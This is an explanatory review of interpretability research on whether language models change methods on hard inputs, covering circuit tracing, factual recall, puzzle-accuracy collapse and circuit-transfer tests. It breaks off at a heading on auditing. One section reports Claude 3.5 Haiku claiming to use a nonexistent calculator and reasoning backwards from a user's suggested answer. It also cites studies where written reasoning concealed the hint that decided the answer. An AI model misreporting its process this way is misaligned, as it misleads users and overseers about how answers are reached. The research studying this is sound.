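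GPT-2 small seems to make enough mistakes for a proper test. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy on the name task, much lower than 99.3%, perhaps because the right name had to be the model's top choice, not just score higher than the other name. Researchers could measure the backups separately on right and wrong answers and compare the results with Ahmad and colleagues' slopes. For example, if the name movers' signal is at half its usual strength, the contribution of head 11.2 should rise by only about 0.06. A much larger rise would suggest that the model has a separate way of bringing in backups on difficult sentences.

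## When a language model cannot work out the answer: guesses in written reasoning and factual recall

A backup head can only copy a name that earlier parts of the model have singled out. Sometimes no part of a model can supply the answer, as when someone asks for the cosine of a large number or the birthplace of an obscure person. Language models often answer such questions anyway.

### A calculation, a guess and a step worked out backwards

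*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced three short pieces of written reasoning by Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the method that revealed its two pathways for addition. In the easy case, one step was to find the square root of 0.64. Haiku wrote 0.8, and the trace showed that it reached that answer from the square root of 64, so the written step matched the internal one.

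In the next case, Haiku needed to compute cos(23423), which it can't do directly. It wrote that it was using a calculator, although it had none, and gave a value. The trace showed no sign of a calculation.

In the last case, Haiku had to find the same cosine and then multiply it by 5, but the user said they had worked out the whole problem by hand and gotten 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. (In radians, the true value is about 0.755.) In the trace, the 4 in the user's message and the 5 in the multiplication step led to 0.8.

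Interventions on the real model support this account. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or division by 5 moved the answer away from 0.8. When Lindsey and colleagues varied the answer that the user suggested, Haiku's reasoning on the cosine problem consistently ended at the suggested answer. But on the square root problem, it always found that the root of 64 is 8 and reached the right result.

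So the hint determined the answer where Haiku couldn't calculate and had little effect where it could, as we would expect of a fallback. But the two functions differ in more than difficulty, and comparing them doesn't show how hard a problem must be before the change happens. A better test would use one function with gradually harder inputs, such as the square roots of 0.64, 0.6724 and 0.674041 (0.8, 0.82 and 0.821), and measure how strongly a wrong hint affects each answer.

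It is also unclear what makes Haiku use the hint. That probably depends on where its attention heads attend, and the tracing method takes attention patterns as given without explaining how they form.

### What the traces leave out

The traces come from a substitute for the model's MLPs, and the substitute is imperfect. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built several for a small 18-layer model. With the largest one in place, the model's top prediction for the next token stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts. (They had left out prompts where the model was very confident, which probably made the test harder.)

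To trace a particular prompt, they add a correction wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's. These corrections, which nobody can interpret, make the final outputs match exactly. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the substitute could still reach the same output by a different mechanism.

This matters more for the guess than for the backward step, which is supported by a visible path that responds to interventions. The evidence for the guess is only that no calculation was visible, and one could be hidden in the corrections. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that Haiku might, for instance, favour values near 1 or −1, which are the most common cosines. This would be a reasonable heuristic, since about 29% of angles have a cosine above 0.9 or below −0.9, although these values make up only 10% of the range.

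Lindsey and colleagues also chose these three examples from cases where their method worked. They say it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they had a clear idea of what they might find in these three. The traces show that Haiku can invent a step or derive it from a hint, but not how often it does either.

### How Haiku declines to answer

Haiku sometimes declines to answer instead of guessing. It declines when asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, because the name is unfamiliar. Lindsey and colleagues traced this to "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks a question. "Known answer" features suppress them when the name is familiar, such as Michael Jordan, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

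This resembles a real gate much more than anything in the bracket task. Lindsey and colleagues also manipulated the signal that operates it. When they activated the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features for Michael Jordan, it sometimes gave words that suggest uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical".

However, the signal seems to depend on whether the name is familiar, not on whether Haiku knows the particular fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Some "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline. A familiar name can therefore lead Haiku to guess at a fact it does not know instead of declining.

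The account is incomplete. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Michael Jordan.

### Remembering a fact, inferring it from a name, or guessing

For factual recall, rarity is the natural measure of difficulty, since models are less likely to recall facts that seldom appear in their training data. But a correct answer doesn't show that the model recalled the fact. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have recalled her birthplace or guessed from her Swedish-sounding name.

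Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, separated these possibilities in GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. They called a prediction confident if it ranked in the model's top three for at least five rewordings of the question. They also filtered for cues such as a name that suggests a nationality, and used Wikipedia page views to estimate whether the model was likely to know the fact.

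Then they applied *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching. They corrupted the model's input about the subject, restored the original activity at one position and layer, and measured how much of the prediction's lost probability came back. The results for GPT-2 XL differed between the groups:

| Group | Prompts | Where restoring activity helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Popular subjects, with confident and correct answers and no detected cue | Middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token |
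| Heuristic | Invented subjects, with confident answers that fit a cue | No single place |
| Guesswork | Real subjects, with plausible but unconfident answers | Late layers at the prompt's last token |
| Ordinary text | Wikipedia sentences that don't continue with a fact | Late layers at the prompt's last token |

Blocking attention from the last token to the subject lowered the probability of the model's prediction by about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for ordinary text. Guesswork therefore seems to rely less on the subject than exact recall does, and more on the rest of the wording, such as "was born in", which makes any city or country plausible.

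When Saynova and colleagues mixed the three kinds of factual answer in roughly equal parts, the average result looked like exact recall, although 67% of the prompts were of the other two kinds. They suspect that exact recall dominated because its predictions are more confident. They also found signs of similar mixing in a set of 1,209 correct answers from an influential earlier study, where 510 probably relied on heuristics and 365 were about subjects probably too obscure for the model to have memorised.

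It is less certain that the groups represent separate methods. A small classifier predicted which of the four groups a prompt belonged to from the tracing results with 72–78% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. But the groups also contain different kinds of prompts, and the classifier may have learned some of those differences. Saynova and colleagues also report that their results change when they look only at high- or low-probability predictions within a group, so the model's confidence may explain part of the pattern.

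The measure also depends on how much the other layers contribute. Suppose the late layers add the same amount to an answer's logit in every case. If the model remembers the fact, the middle layers add much more, so restoring the late layers alone recovers a smaller share of the lost probability. The late layers would then look important only for guesses, even though their contribution is the same in both cases. To test whether the model combines recall and guessing or switches between them, researchers could use one type of question, order the subjects by page views, and measure how much each part of the model adds to the logits as subjects get rarer.

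### What uncertainty does to the output

A model with little information about the next word can still guess from how common each word is. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that Pythia-410M's less certain predictions were closer to the overall word frequencies in the training data.

They traced some of this to *token frequency neurons* in the last layer, which shift every token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency:

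change in logit = k × (log frequency − average log frequency)

Suppose one name is 100 times as common as another, and k = 0.5. The common name then gains 0.5 × log 100, or about 2.3, on the rare one. If the rare name was ahead by 5, it stays ahead by 2.7. If it was ahead by only 1, the common name ends up ahead by 1.3. The same boost can therefore change the answer when recall is weak but not when it is strong, even without a gate.

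Moving the output towards the word frequencies can favour rare words over common ones. The neuron that Stolfo and colleagues examined most closely lowers the logits of common words and raises those of rare ones. This brings the output closer to the word frequencies because the model, on average, predicts common words more often than they occur. These experiments used general text, so they don't show that the neurons supply guesses about facts.

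Stolfo and colleagues also studied *entropy neurons*, which lower the model's confidence without favouring any word. These neurons make the residual stream larger in directions that hardly affect the logits, so the normalisation before the output shrinks all the logits. For example, if the top two logits fall from 6 and 3 to 3 and 1.5, the top word's probability falls from 95% to 82% (ignoring all other words). The same word stays on top, so an entropy neuron can't replace one answer with another.

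The strongest neuron of this kind in GPT-2 small plays a large role when text repeats, which is when the model is most confident, so its activity is not a simple signal of difficulty. Keeping that activity from rising above its earlier average reduced the spread of the model's predictions by up to 70%. The neuron makes correct predictions slightly worse but makes confident mistakes less severe.

### Puzzles on which accuracy collapses

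Written reasoning gives a model more steps than its layers allow, so it should help with long problems. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested how much it helps, using four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.

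"The Illusion of Thinking" tested reasoning models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on puzzles of increasing size. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some size. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the size where accuracy collapsed they began to write less, even though they were usually far below the length limit. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt did not help.

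Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the experiments measured something other than reasoning:

- Long solutions may not fit in the output. Some models wrote that they would stop listing moves to avoid making the answer too long.
- In River Crossing, pairs of people cross in a small boat under certain restrictions. With six or more pairs and three places in the boat, the puzzle has no solution, yet models got a score of zero for not solving it.
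- Several models did very well when they could write a program for 15 disks instead of listing the moves, although Lawsen ran only a few trials.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable puzzles and the towers with more than 12 disks. They replied that models already failed on River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and on the Tower of Hanoi with about eight disks. By Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the eight-disk solution takes about 2,550 tokens, well below the limit of 64,000. The first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. Shojaee and colleagues also consider a program poor evidence of reasoning, because models have probably seen standard solutions in training.

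The output limit therefore can't explain most of the collapse, and Lawsen accepts that the collapse begins well before the limit. Lawsen argues that models stop before the limit forces them to, but this doesn't explain wrong moves near the start. The objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a replication, reports that models solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs but almost never solved it at some intermediate sizes, so the number of pairs is evidently a poor measure of this puzzle's difficulty.

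The collapse also did not reflect a general limit of written reasoning. In May 2026, an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026).

### Why the curve does not reveal a switch

As with sums and brackets, a sudden fall in accuracy need not mean a new method. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small inaccuracies in attention add up over a long task, and that the model makes a mistake when their total crosses a threshold. Accuracy then depends on the task's length, c, and two numbers fitted to each model and prompt: r, which reflects the amount of noise, and q, the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. When q = 2, their formula simplifies to

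accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

The table compares this formula, with r = 0.0001, with a constant risk of error at each step. The last column is the p^t formula for independent errors, set to give the same accuracy at length 100:

| Length of task | Accumulating inaccuracies | Constant risk per step |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

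When errors accumulate over the steps of a problem, accuracy stays almost perfect at first and then falls quickly as the problem gets longer. In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so two extra disks could lower a model's accuracy from 98% to 22% even if its method stays the same.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the full formula on eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, using about 200,000 prompts and three reasoning models. The formula fitted well in most cases, deviated systematically in some and failed completely in one. They also found some evidence that models use inconsistent procedures for arithmetic. A good fit doesn't rule out a switch to heuristics, because a formula with two adjustable numbers can match many smooth curves.

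Shojaee and colleagues repeated their test on DeepSeek-R1 with random token sampling turned off, and the collapse remained. This makes it less likely that unlucky token choices were the main cause, but inaccuracies inside the model could still be responsible.

One of their results is harder to explain with a single procedure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. If every move had the same chance of error, the first error would not come earlier in a longer puzzle. The model may have used a different method for the larger tower, or the same method with less written work. The outputs alone are not enough to tell which.

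More detailed outputs make it a little easier to tell why a model fails. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the best strategy for two of the puzzles and requires them to write both the move and the resulting position at each step, which distinguishes choosing a wrong move from losing track of the pieces. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses nine puzzles, attributes collapse on the Tower of Hanoi to limits on tracking the position over many moves. Such a collapse would be a failure to carry out a procedure and wouldn't show that the models had switched to a different one.

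### What the written reasoning reveals

Reasoning models write more on problems that people find hard. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) compared people and models on three sets of problems. On the main set, made up of visual puzzles, the length of the models' reasoning correlated weakly with the time people took (0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model).

But among people who tried the same puzzle, those who solved it had spent about 27% longer on average than those who failed, while the models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. The failed attempts also contained more hedging words, such as "wait" and "actually", even after Wang adjusted for length.

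This does not necessarily conflict with the shorter reasoning that Shojaee and colleagues observed near collapse, because they compared puzzles of different sizes, while Wang compared successes and failures on the same puzzle. Wang also had only one attempt per model on each puzzle, so the result partly reflects differences between models. The length of the text shows that a model's behaviour varies with difficulty, but not which internal signal is responsible.

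The content of the reasoning changes as well. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE of Thinking*, labelled the steps that six models wrote on 115 competition problems and on a simple and a hard variation of each. Both variations changed the wording only slightly, but the hard one required a different approach. Qwen3-8B solved 94% of the simple variations and 84% of the hard ones. For all six models, the mix of steps moved further from the original on the hard variations than on the simple ones, even in the first few steps.

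Song and colleagues use "heuristics" to mean purposeful steps, such as splitting a problem into cases, rather than crude shortcuts. The hard versions call for another approach, so a good solver could also use a different mix of steps. The result is evidence against the idea that models simply repeat the old solution, but it doesn't show that they fall back on something cruder.

A model's written reasoning may also leave out what determined its answer. *Reasoning for No Reason* describes experiments at Anthropic in which hints led models to wrong answers, and the models' written reasoning often did not give the hint as the reason. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) probed and intervened on models' internal activity and concluded that models trained to follow instructions often settle on an answer before they write any reasoning.

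Other evidence suggests that step-by-step prompting changes a model's computation, at least in larger models. Chen, Plaat and van Stein took features from runs where a model reasoned step by step through school mathematics problems and patched them into runs where it answered directly. This made the answer significantly more probable in Pythia-2.8B but had no reliable effect in Pythia-70M.

Sorting problems by difficulty could help reconcile these results. On an easy problem, the model's early answer may already be correct, which would make the written reasoning redundant. On a hard problem, a probe might find no stable answer until the model has written out the relevant steps, which would suggest that those steps help produce the answer. Or the probe might find an early guess that stays the same to the end, regardless of the steps in between. Researchers could then change that guess and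 check whether the written steps change to support it, which would test for the backward reasoning that Haiku showed on the cosine problem.

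## Testing whether two circuits are two methods, and where the change falls

Outputs alone rarely show whether a model has changed its method on hard instances. Comparing a circuit found on easy instances with one found on hard instances can also mislead, as two papers from 2026 show. The comparison can miss a change of method, because one circuit can contain two methods, or suggest a change that didn't happen, because two different circuits can do the same thing.

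Rai and colleagues' mixed circuit worked on both sums and list look-ups. Of its connections, 28% were in both of the circuits found for the separate tasks, 15% were only in the circuit for sums, 55% were only in the circuit for look-ups, and 2% were in neither. The search had evidently joined two methods instead of finding a more general one. It doesn't always join them successfully. With a cruder way of scoring connections, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on sums but only 0.08 on look-ups.

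### Transfer between versions of a task

Rai and colleagues then asked whether a single task can also involve several methods. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks, varying details such as the number of people in a sentence or the position of the item asked about. For each version, they found a circuit in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B, leaving out tasks that the model did badly. They tested each circuit on other versions of the same task. The scores for all combinations form a *transfer matrix*.

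When a circuit from version i is tested on version j, its shortfall is

Δ(i→j) = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j)

Here f is faithfulness, C_i and C_j are the circuits found from versions i and j, and D_j is the test set for version j. The formula compares the faithfulness of the two circuits on version j's test prompts.

Small shortfalls can arise by chance, so Rai and colleagues estimated a *noise floor* for each version. They drew two random samples from the version's 200 test prompts, with repeats allowed, and compared the same circuit's scores on both. They did this 2,000 times and set the floor at the difference that only 5% of the comparisons exceeded. The median floor was 0.056, and the highest was 0.219. A transfer counted as failed if the shortfall was larger than both versions' floors.

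| Task | Both directions work | One direction works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name prediction | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| List look-up | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Rai and colleagues treat the seven two-way failures as their strongest evidence for different methods. One comes from Llama-3.1-8B on lists of eight pairs. On questions about the last pair, the first pair's circuit scored 0.52 and the last pair's own circuit scored 0.91. On questions about the first pair, the last pair's circuit scored 0.79 and the first pair's own circuit scored 0.97.

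This may not be a change of method, since position determines the answer at both ends of a list. The model may use different components to point to the first and last places. Two failures in Qwen2.5-7B, between a middle pair and the last pair, fit the three retrieval mechanisms better. The failure that occurred in all three models has little to do with difficulty, because it came from replacing names like "Mary" with labels like "Person X".

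One-way transfer is harder to interpret. It could mean that one circuit contains the other's method plus something extra, as we would expect if a network added a fallback on hard instances. But it could also mean that the search found a better circuit for one version than the other. On lists of three pairs in Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found from those lists scored only 0.41, while the circuit found from lists of eight pairs scored 1.55. If a circuit does badly on its own version, its failure on another version is weak evidence about the model's method.

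Rai and colleagues illustrate one-way transfer with an addition example, in which a circuit found from a group of three-number sums also covers two-number sums, but a circuit found from two-number sums doesn't cover three-number sums. Their full results support this only weakly. The circuit they found directly from two-number sums scored 0.90 on three-number sums, the same as the circuit for three-number sums. With the cruder scoring method, the figures were 0.83 and 0.91, which does suggest some asymmetry. I would not conclude from this that the model uses a new method when a third number is added.

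Their results for sentences that repeat the right name are more informative about difficulty. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on ordinary sentences scored 0.61 on these harder sentences, slightly better than the circuit found on the harder sentences themselves (0.56). This agrees with the earlier finding that GPT-2 still uses its usual heads on such sentences. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ordinary circuit scored 0.83 and the harder sentences' own circuit scored 0.98, although the model got every sentence of both kinds right.

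The noise floor accounts for the choice of test prompts but not for variation in the search itself. Circuits from two halves of the same version's data had an overlap of only 0.58, measured as shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for two-way failures. So most versions' circuits differed from each other about as much as two circuits for the same version would.

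### Grouping instances by their attribution scores

If a dataset contains instances solved by several methods, it would help to separate them before searching for circuits. Rai and colleagues tried to do this without using the version labels. For each instance, they scored how much each connection contributed to the answer and kept the highest-scoring connections that together made up 99% of the total. They compressed each instance's list to 20 numbers and grouped similar instances with a standard clustering algorithm. Then they found a circuit for each group.

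This clustering never put instances from different tasks in the same cluster. In the seven two-way failures, all of the name-prediction instances and 87–99% of the list instances fell into clusters dominated by one version, compared with 50% for random groups. The resulting circuits separated the versions less clearly. Different circuits covered different versions in four of the seven cases, and a fifth showed a weaker pattern. Random groups also produced a visible boundary in two cases.

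On pairs that transferred in one or both directions, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups. Rai and colleagues also had to set the number of clusters to the number of versions, because their automatic rule typically produced about ten clusters when there were only two or three versions. Someone looking for an unknown switch point wouldn't know the number of versions.

Separate clusters aren't necessarily separate methods either. In Llama-3.1-8B, two-number and three-number sums fell into different clusters, but the circuits found directly from each type of sum worked equally well on both types. The scores may reflect the extra number in the prompt rather than a different way of adding.

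### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. The model read five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again. It then had to output the target. The task requires the same copying operation whether the words are common or rare.

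They divided words into four frequency bands, matched the bands for word length, and added a fifth, mixed condition. To find each circuit, they tested connections one at a time and removed those whose removal barely changed the output. They ran this search three times per condition, with new prompts each time, in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

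The circuits varied with word frequency. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped by 0.385 on average, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The difference was small but statistically reliable in all five models. Without the repeated searches, an overlap of 0.366 might have looked like strong evidence of different methods.

To see what the differences did, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that all five conditions shared. They added the connections found in only one band's circuit and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others:

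transfer efficiency = average gain on other conditions / gain on the same condition

In Pythia-1.4B, the gains were 0.733 and 0.756, for a transfer efficiency of 97%. The lowest efficiency for any model was 81%. So connections that seemed specific to rare words helped with common words almost as much. Only 1–2% of the connections specific to one band appeared in all three searches for that band.

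A core of connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. But a stricter rule for choosing the core can greatly reduce recovery. In Pythia-1.4B, the connections found in all five conditions recovered only about 14%, probably because the model has several interchangeable routes and the search keeps different ones each time.

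Bayat Makou and colleagues use the term *phantom specialization* for circuits that look specialised for different inputs when tests find no reliable difference in what they compute. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement found the same broad transfer, with efficiencies of 0.94–0.99.

Some of the evidence is weaker than the rest. Connections from a band helped slightly more on that band, by 0.016–0.029. This advantage almost disappeared when the ablation set activity to zero, but zeroing also broke the larger models. When the ablation used averages, the advantage reached about 0.07 in two models but was not statistically significant.

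They also swapped internal activity between prompts from different bands. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the output matched the answer to the prompt that supplied the activity at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band worked equally well. But the reported swaps were in late layers, where the activity may already contain the answer, so they are weak evidence of how the model found it.

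### Keeping connections or keeping whole components

The result also depends on what stays active when researchers test a circuit. Suppose an attention head sends its output to ten later components, and the search selects only one of those connections. *Edge-level evaluation* keeps that connection and ablates the other nine. *Source-level evaluation* keeps all ten, because the head is part of the circuit.

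In Pythia-1.4B, the core shared by all five conditions had an accuracy of 0.12 at the edge level and about 0.97 at the source level. Most of its apparent success at the source level therefore came from connections outside the core. For the same reason, a source-level test could make a circuit found on easy instances appear to handle hard ones, even if it lacks the connections they need. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend edge-level scores as the main measure.

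### A test with two known rules

To check whether a transfer test could detect different methods, Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task with two. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether a small transformer should copy the word after an earlier occurrence of the query or ignore the text and answer from a memorised table. Apart from the cue, the prompts could be identical.

Seven of the ten trained networks learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads in the upper layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, while ablating MLPs did the reverse. This showed, before any circuit search began, that the rules used different components.

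In all six networks, the search found different circuits for the two rules. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789, while circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, compared with the 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.056, so connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

This control is a good check but an easy one, because the rules use largely separate components and the cue determines which rule applies. Two methods in a pretrained model may share most of their components or act on the same instance, and the control doesn't show that the test would distinguish such methods.

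Bayat Makou and colleagues name several other limits. The smallest advantage the test could reliably detect was 0.013–0.026, depending on the model. The test kept or removed each connection at all token positions at once, so it could miss a model using the same connection at different positions. It also could not detect different information passing through the same component.

### How far the two papers conflict

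The papers agree where their tasks are most alike. Completing a repeated sequence is similar to the copying task, and all nine pairs that Rai and colleagues tested transferred in both directions. Rai and colleagues also changed the prompts more than Bayat Makou and colleagues did. Adding a third person to a sentence might change what a model has to compute, whereas using rare words needn't.

Rai and colleagues cite low overlap between circuits as evidence of different methods, but Bayat Makou and colleagues found even lower overlap between circuits that worked interchangeably. Their results also weaken the case for treating one-way transfer as a sign of different methods. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from rarer words got 92.1% of prompts with common words right, while circuits from common words got only 71.7% of prompts with rarer words right. They attribute the gap to size, since the circuits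 from rarer words retained more connections.

Differences in circuit quality might explain the one-way transfers in Rai and colleagues' study. Differences in size can't, because every circuit had 5% of the model's connections. Rai and colleagues used gradients to score connections, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found that a similar method worked badly on their task. In models above 160 million parameters, that method preserved 2–15% of accuracy at circuit sizes where their own pruning method preserved 79–99%.

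This criticism applies least to the seven two-way failures. In the copying task, circuits from repeated searches differed in structure but performed almost identically on each other's data, so search noise alone might not cause failures in both directions. Still, Rai and colleagues should repeat the searches for those seven pairs, preferably with a pruning method. The other 86 failures are too ambiguous to count as changes of method.

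### When the components match but the signals differ

Successful transfer is also imperfect evidence, because a component can perform the same function using different information on different prompts. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, looked for this in the name task. For each prompt, they traced which signals from earlier components caused an attention head to attend where it did. They then followed those signals back through the model and grouped prompts with similar circuits.

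In GPT-2 small, the prompts formed two groups, depending on whether the correct name came first or second in the opening clause. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups according to their wording. So prompts for the same task can group differently in different models.

GPT-2 used many of the same components for both name orders, but name mover head 9.9 received very different signals in each. In "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", several heads seemed to mark "Mary" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 attended to that mark. This can't work when "Mary" comes first, and the head then appeared to use more general signs of parallel structure.

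These descriptions came from a language model, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. Their method also doesn't trace what leads an MLP to produce a signal. But Rai and colleagues found a related difference in GPT-2 by ablating connections directly. The circuit for prompts with the correct name first, for example, scored 0.87 on those prompts and 0.54 on prompts with the names in the other order, while the circuit for the other order scored above 0.9 on both.

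Whether the model uses two methods for the two name orders depends on the level of description. In both orders, it finds the unrepeated name and copies it, but it seems to find the name in different ways. Researchers who claim that a model switches methods should therefore specify which step changes.

Ablating a whole circuit is an even weaker way to tell methods apart. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLPs, a typical prompt's circuit shared 88.6% of its components with the circuit for the task. But ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits for other tasks. So if ablating the circuit for easy instances breaks hard instances too, this may only show that the model needs those components for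 almost everything.

Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but the neurons that recurred in at least half of the prompts covered only 3.9% of a typical prompt's circuit.

Li and Subramani also found that two scoring methods gave circuits for the same task with an overlap of only 0.23, while one of these methods gave circuits for different tasks with an average overlap of 0.56. Comparing a circuit for easy instances from one scoring method with a circuit for hard instances from another would therefore mostly measure the difference between the scoring methods.

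### Assigning inputs to different procedures

Researchers can also start from candidate procedures instead of circuits. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) looked for the largest set of examples on which one causal model correctly predicted the result of swapping activity between any two of them. This finds where a procedure applies, even if it doesn't apply everywhere.

Pîslar and colleagues extended this idea to several causal models at once. If none fits an input well enough, they assign it to a model with no intermediate steps, which doesn't specify how the network reaches its answer. Raising the required accuracy leaves more inputs unexplained. A study of a switch point should also allow for unexplained inputs, since instances near the switch may fit neither method, and forcing them into either group would make the boundary look sharper than it is.

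Their network for adding three numbers shows another difficulty. Through layer 4, it represented the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it had the total. In between, no hypothesis about which pair it added first fitted perfectly, although the first two numbers fitted best. The network seemed to move gradually from one state to the next.

If harder instances go through the same stages a few layers later, a test at layer 7 would find different states on easy and hard instances even though the method is the same. Something like this happened in the copying task, where the prediction settled at 61–72% of the model's depth for common words and 78–90% for rare ones. Researchers should therefore compare whole sequences of layers, not only one layer.

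### Locating a switch point

None of these studies finds the difficulty at which a network switches methods, but their techniques can be combined to do so. Suppose a network reads short programs and reports the value of a variable defined through a chain of one to six references. Method A follows the references in order. Method B gives the last digit in the program, which is often right. All programs have the same length, and each answer is equally common for every number of references.

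We search for a circuit three times at each level, using new programs each time but the same search method, circuit size and ablation. To keep errors out of the comparison, we start with programs that the network answers correctly. We then test each circuit on the programs from the other two searches at its level, which gives 36 comparisons. Suppose about 95% of the shortfalls are at most 0.05. The noise floor is then 0.05, which includes variation in the search as well as in the test programs.

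Next, we test every circuit at every level, using edge-level evaluation. The invented scores below are averages over the three searches:

| Circuit found at | Tested at 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Level 2 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Level 3 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Level 4 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
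| Level 5 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Level 6 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The circuit from level 3 has a shortfall of 0.90 − 0.61 = 0.29 at level 4, and the circuit from level 4 has one of 0.90 − 0.72 = 0.18 at level 3. Between all other neighbouring levels, the shortfall is at most 0.03, well below the noise floor. If the circuits changed gradually, they would transfer well between all neighbouring levels and fail only between distant ones. If the network kept A and added B, the circuit from level 4 should still work at level 3.

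The matrix suggests a change between levels 3 and 4, but a gradual blend of the two methods could produce the same pattern. A circuit includes only a limited number of the highest-ranked connections. If A's connections slowly lose importance, B's may replace many of them in the circuit at one level, even though both methods run at every level.

To test for this, we need programs on which A and B give different answers. (In the name task, Nainani and colleagues' sentences with three mentions of the right name serve this purpose.) We patch in activity from a program where A would give another digit, only at the components that carry A's result, and measure how much that digit's logit rises. Then we do the same for B. Here are two possible results:

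| Rise in logit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-off: patching A | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hand-off: patching B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Blend: patching A | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Blend: patching B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

In both cases, A has the larger effect up to level 3 and B does from level 4, so the network's answers would change at the same point. A's effect changes abruptly at that point only in the hand-off.

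We can check this by fitting A's effects with a straight line and with a step between levels 3 and 4. For the hand-off, the squared errors add up to 2.47 for the line and 0.01 for the step. For the blend, they add up to 0.01 for the line and 0.73 for the step.

We placed the step between levels 3 and 4 after seeing the data, so we would repeat the patches on new programs at both levels. If there is a hand-off, patching A should change most answers at level 3 and almost none at level 4. We would also repeat the patches across layers, in case A's result appears in a later layer at level 4 than at level 3.

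## What a circuit found on easy inputs tells an auditor about hard ones

Suppose a developer gives an auditor a circuit that preserves 92% of a model's behaviour on a test set, and concludes that the circuit explains how the model does the task. The evidence comes only from the test set, where hard inputs may be rare or missing, yet the developer applies the conclusion to every input the model might receive.

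### How an average hides hard inputs

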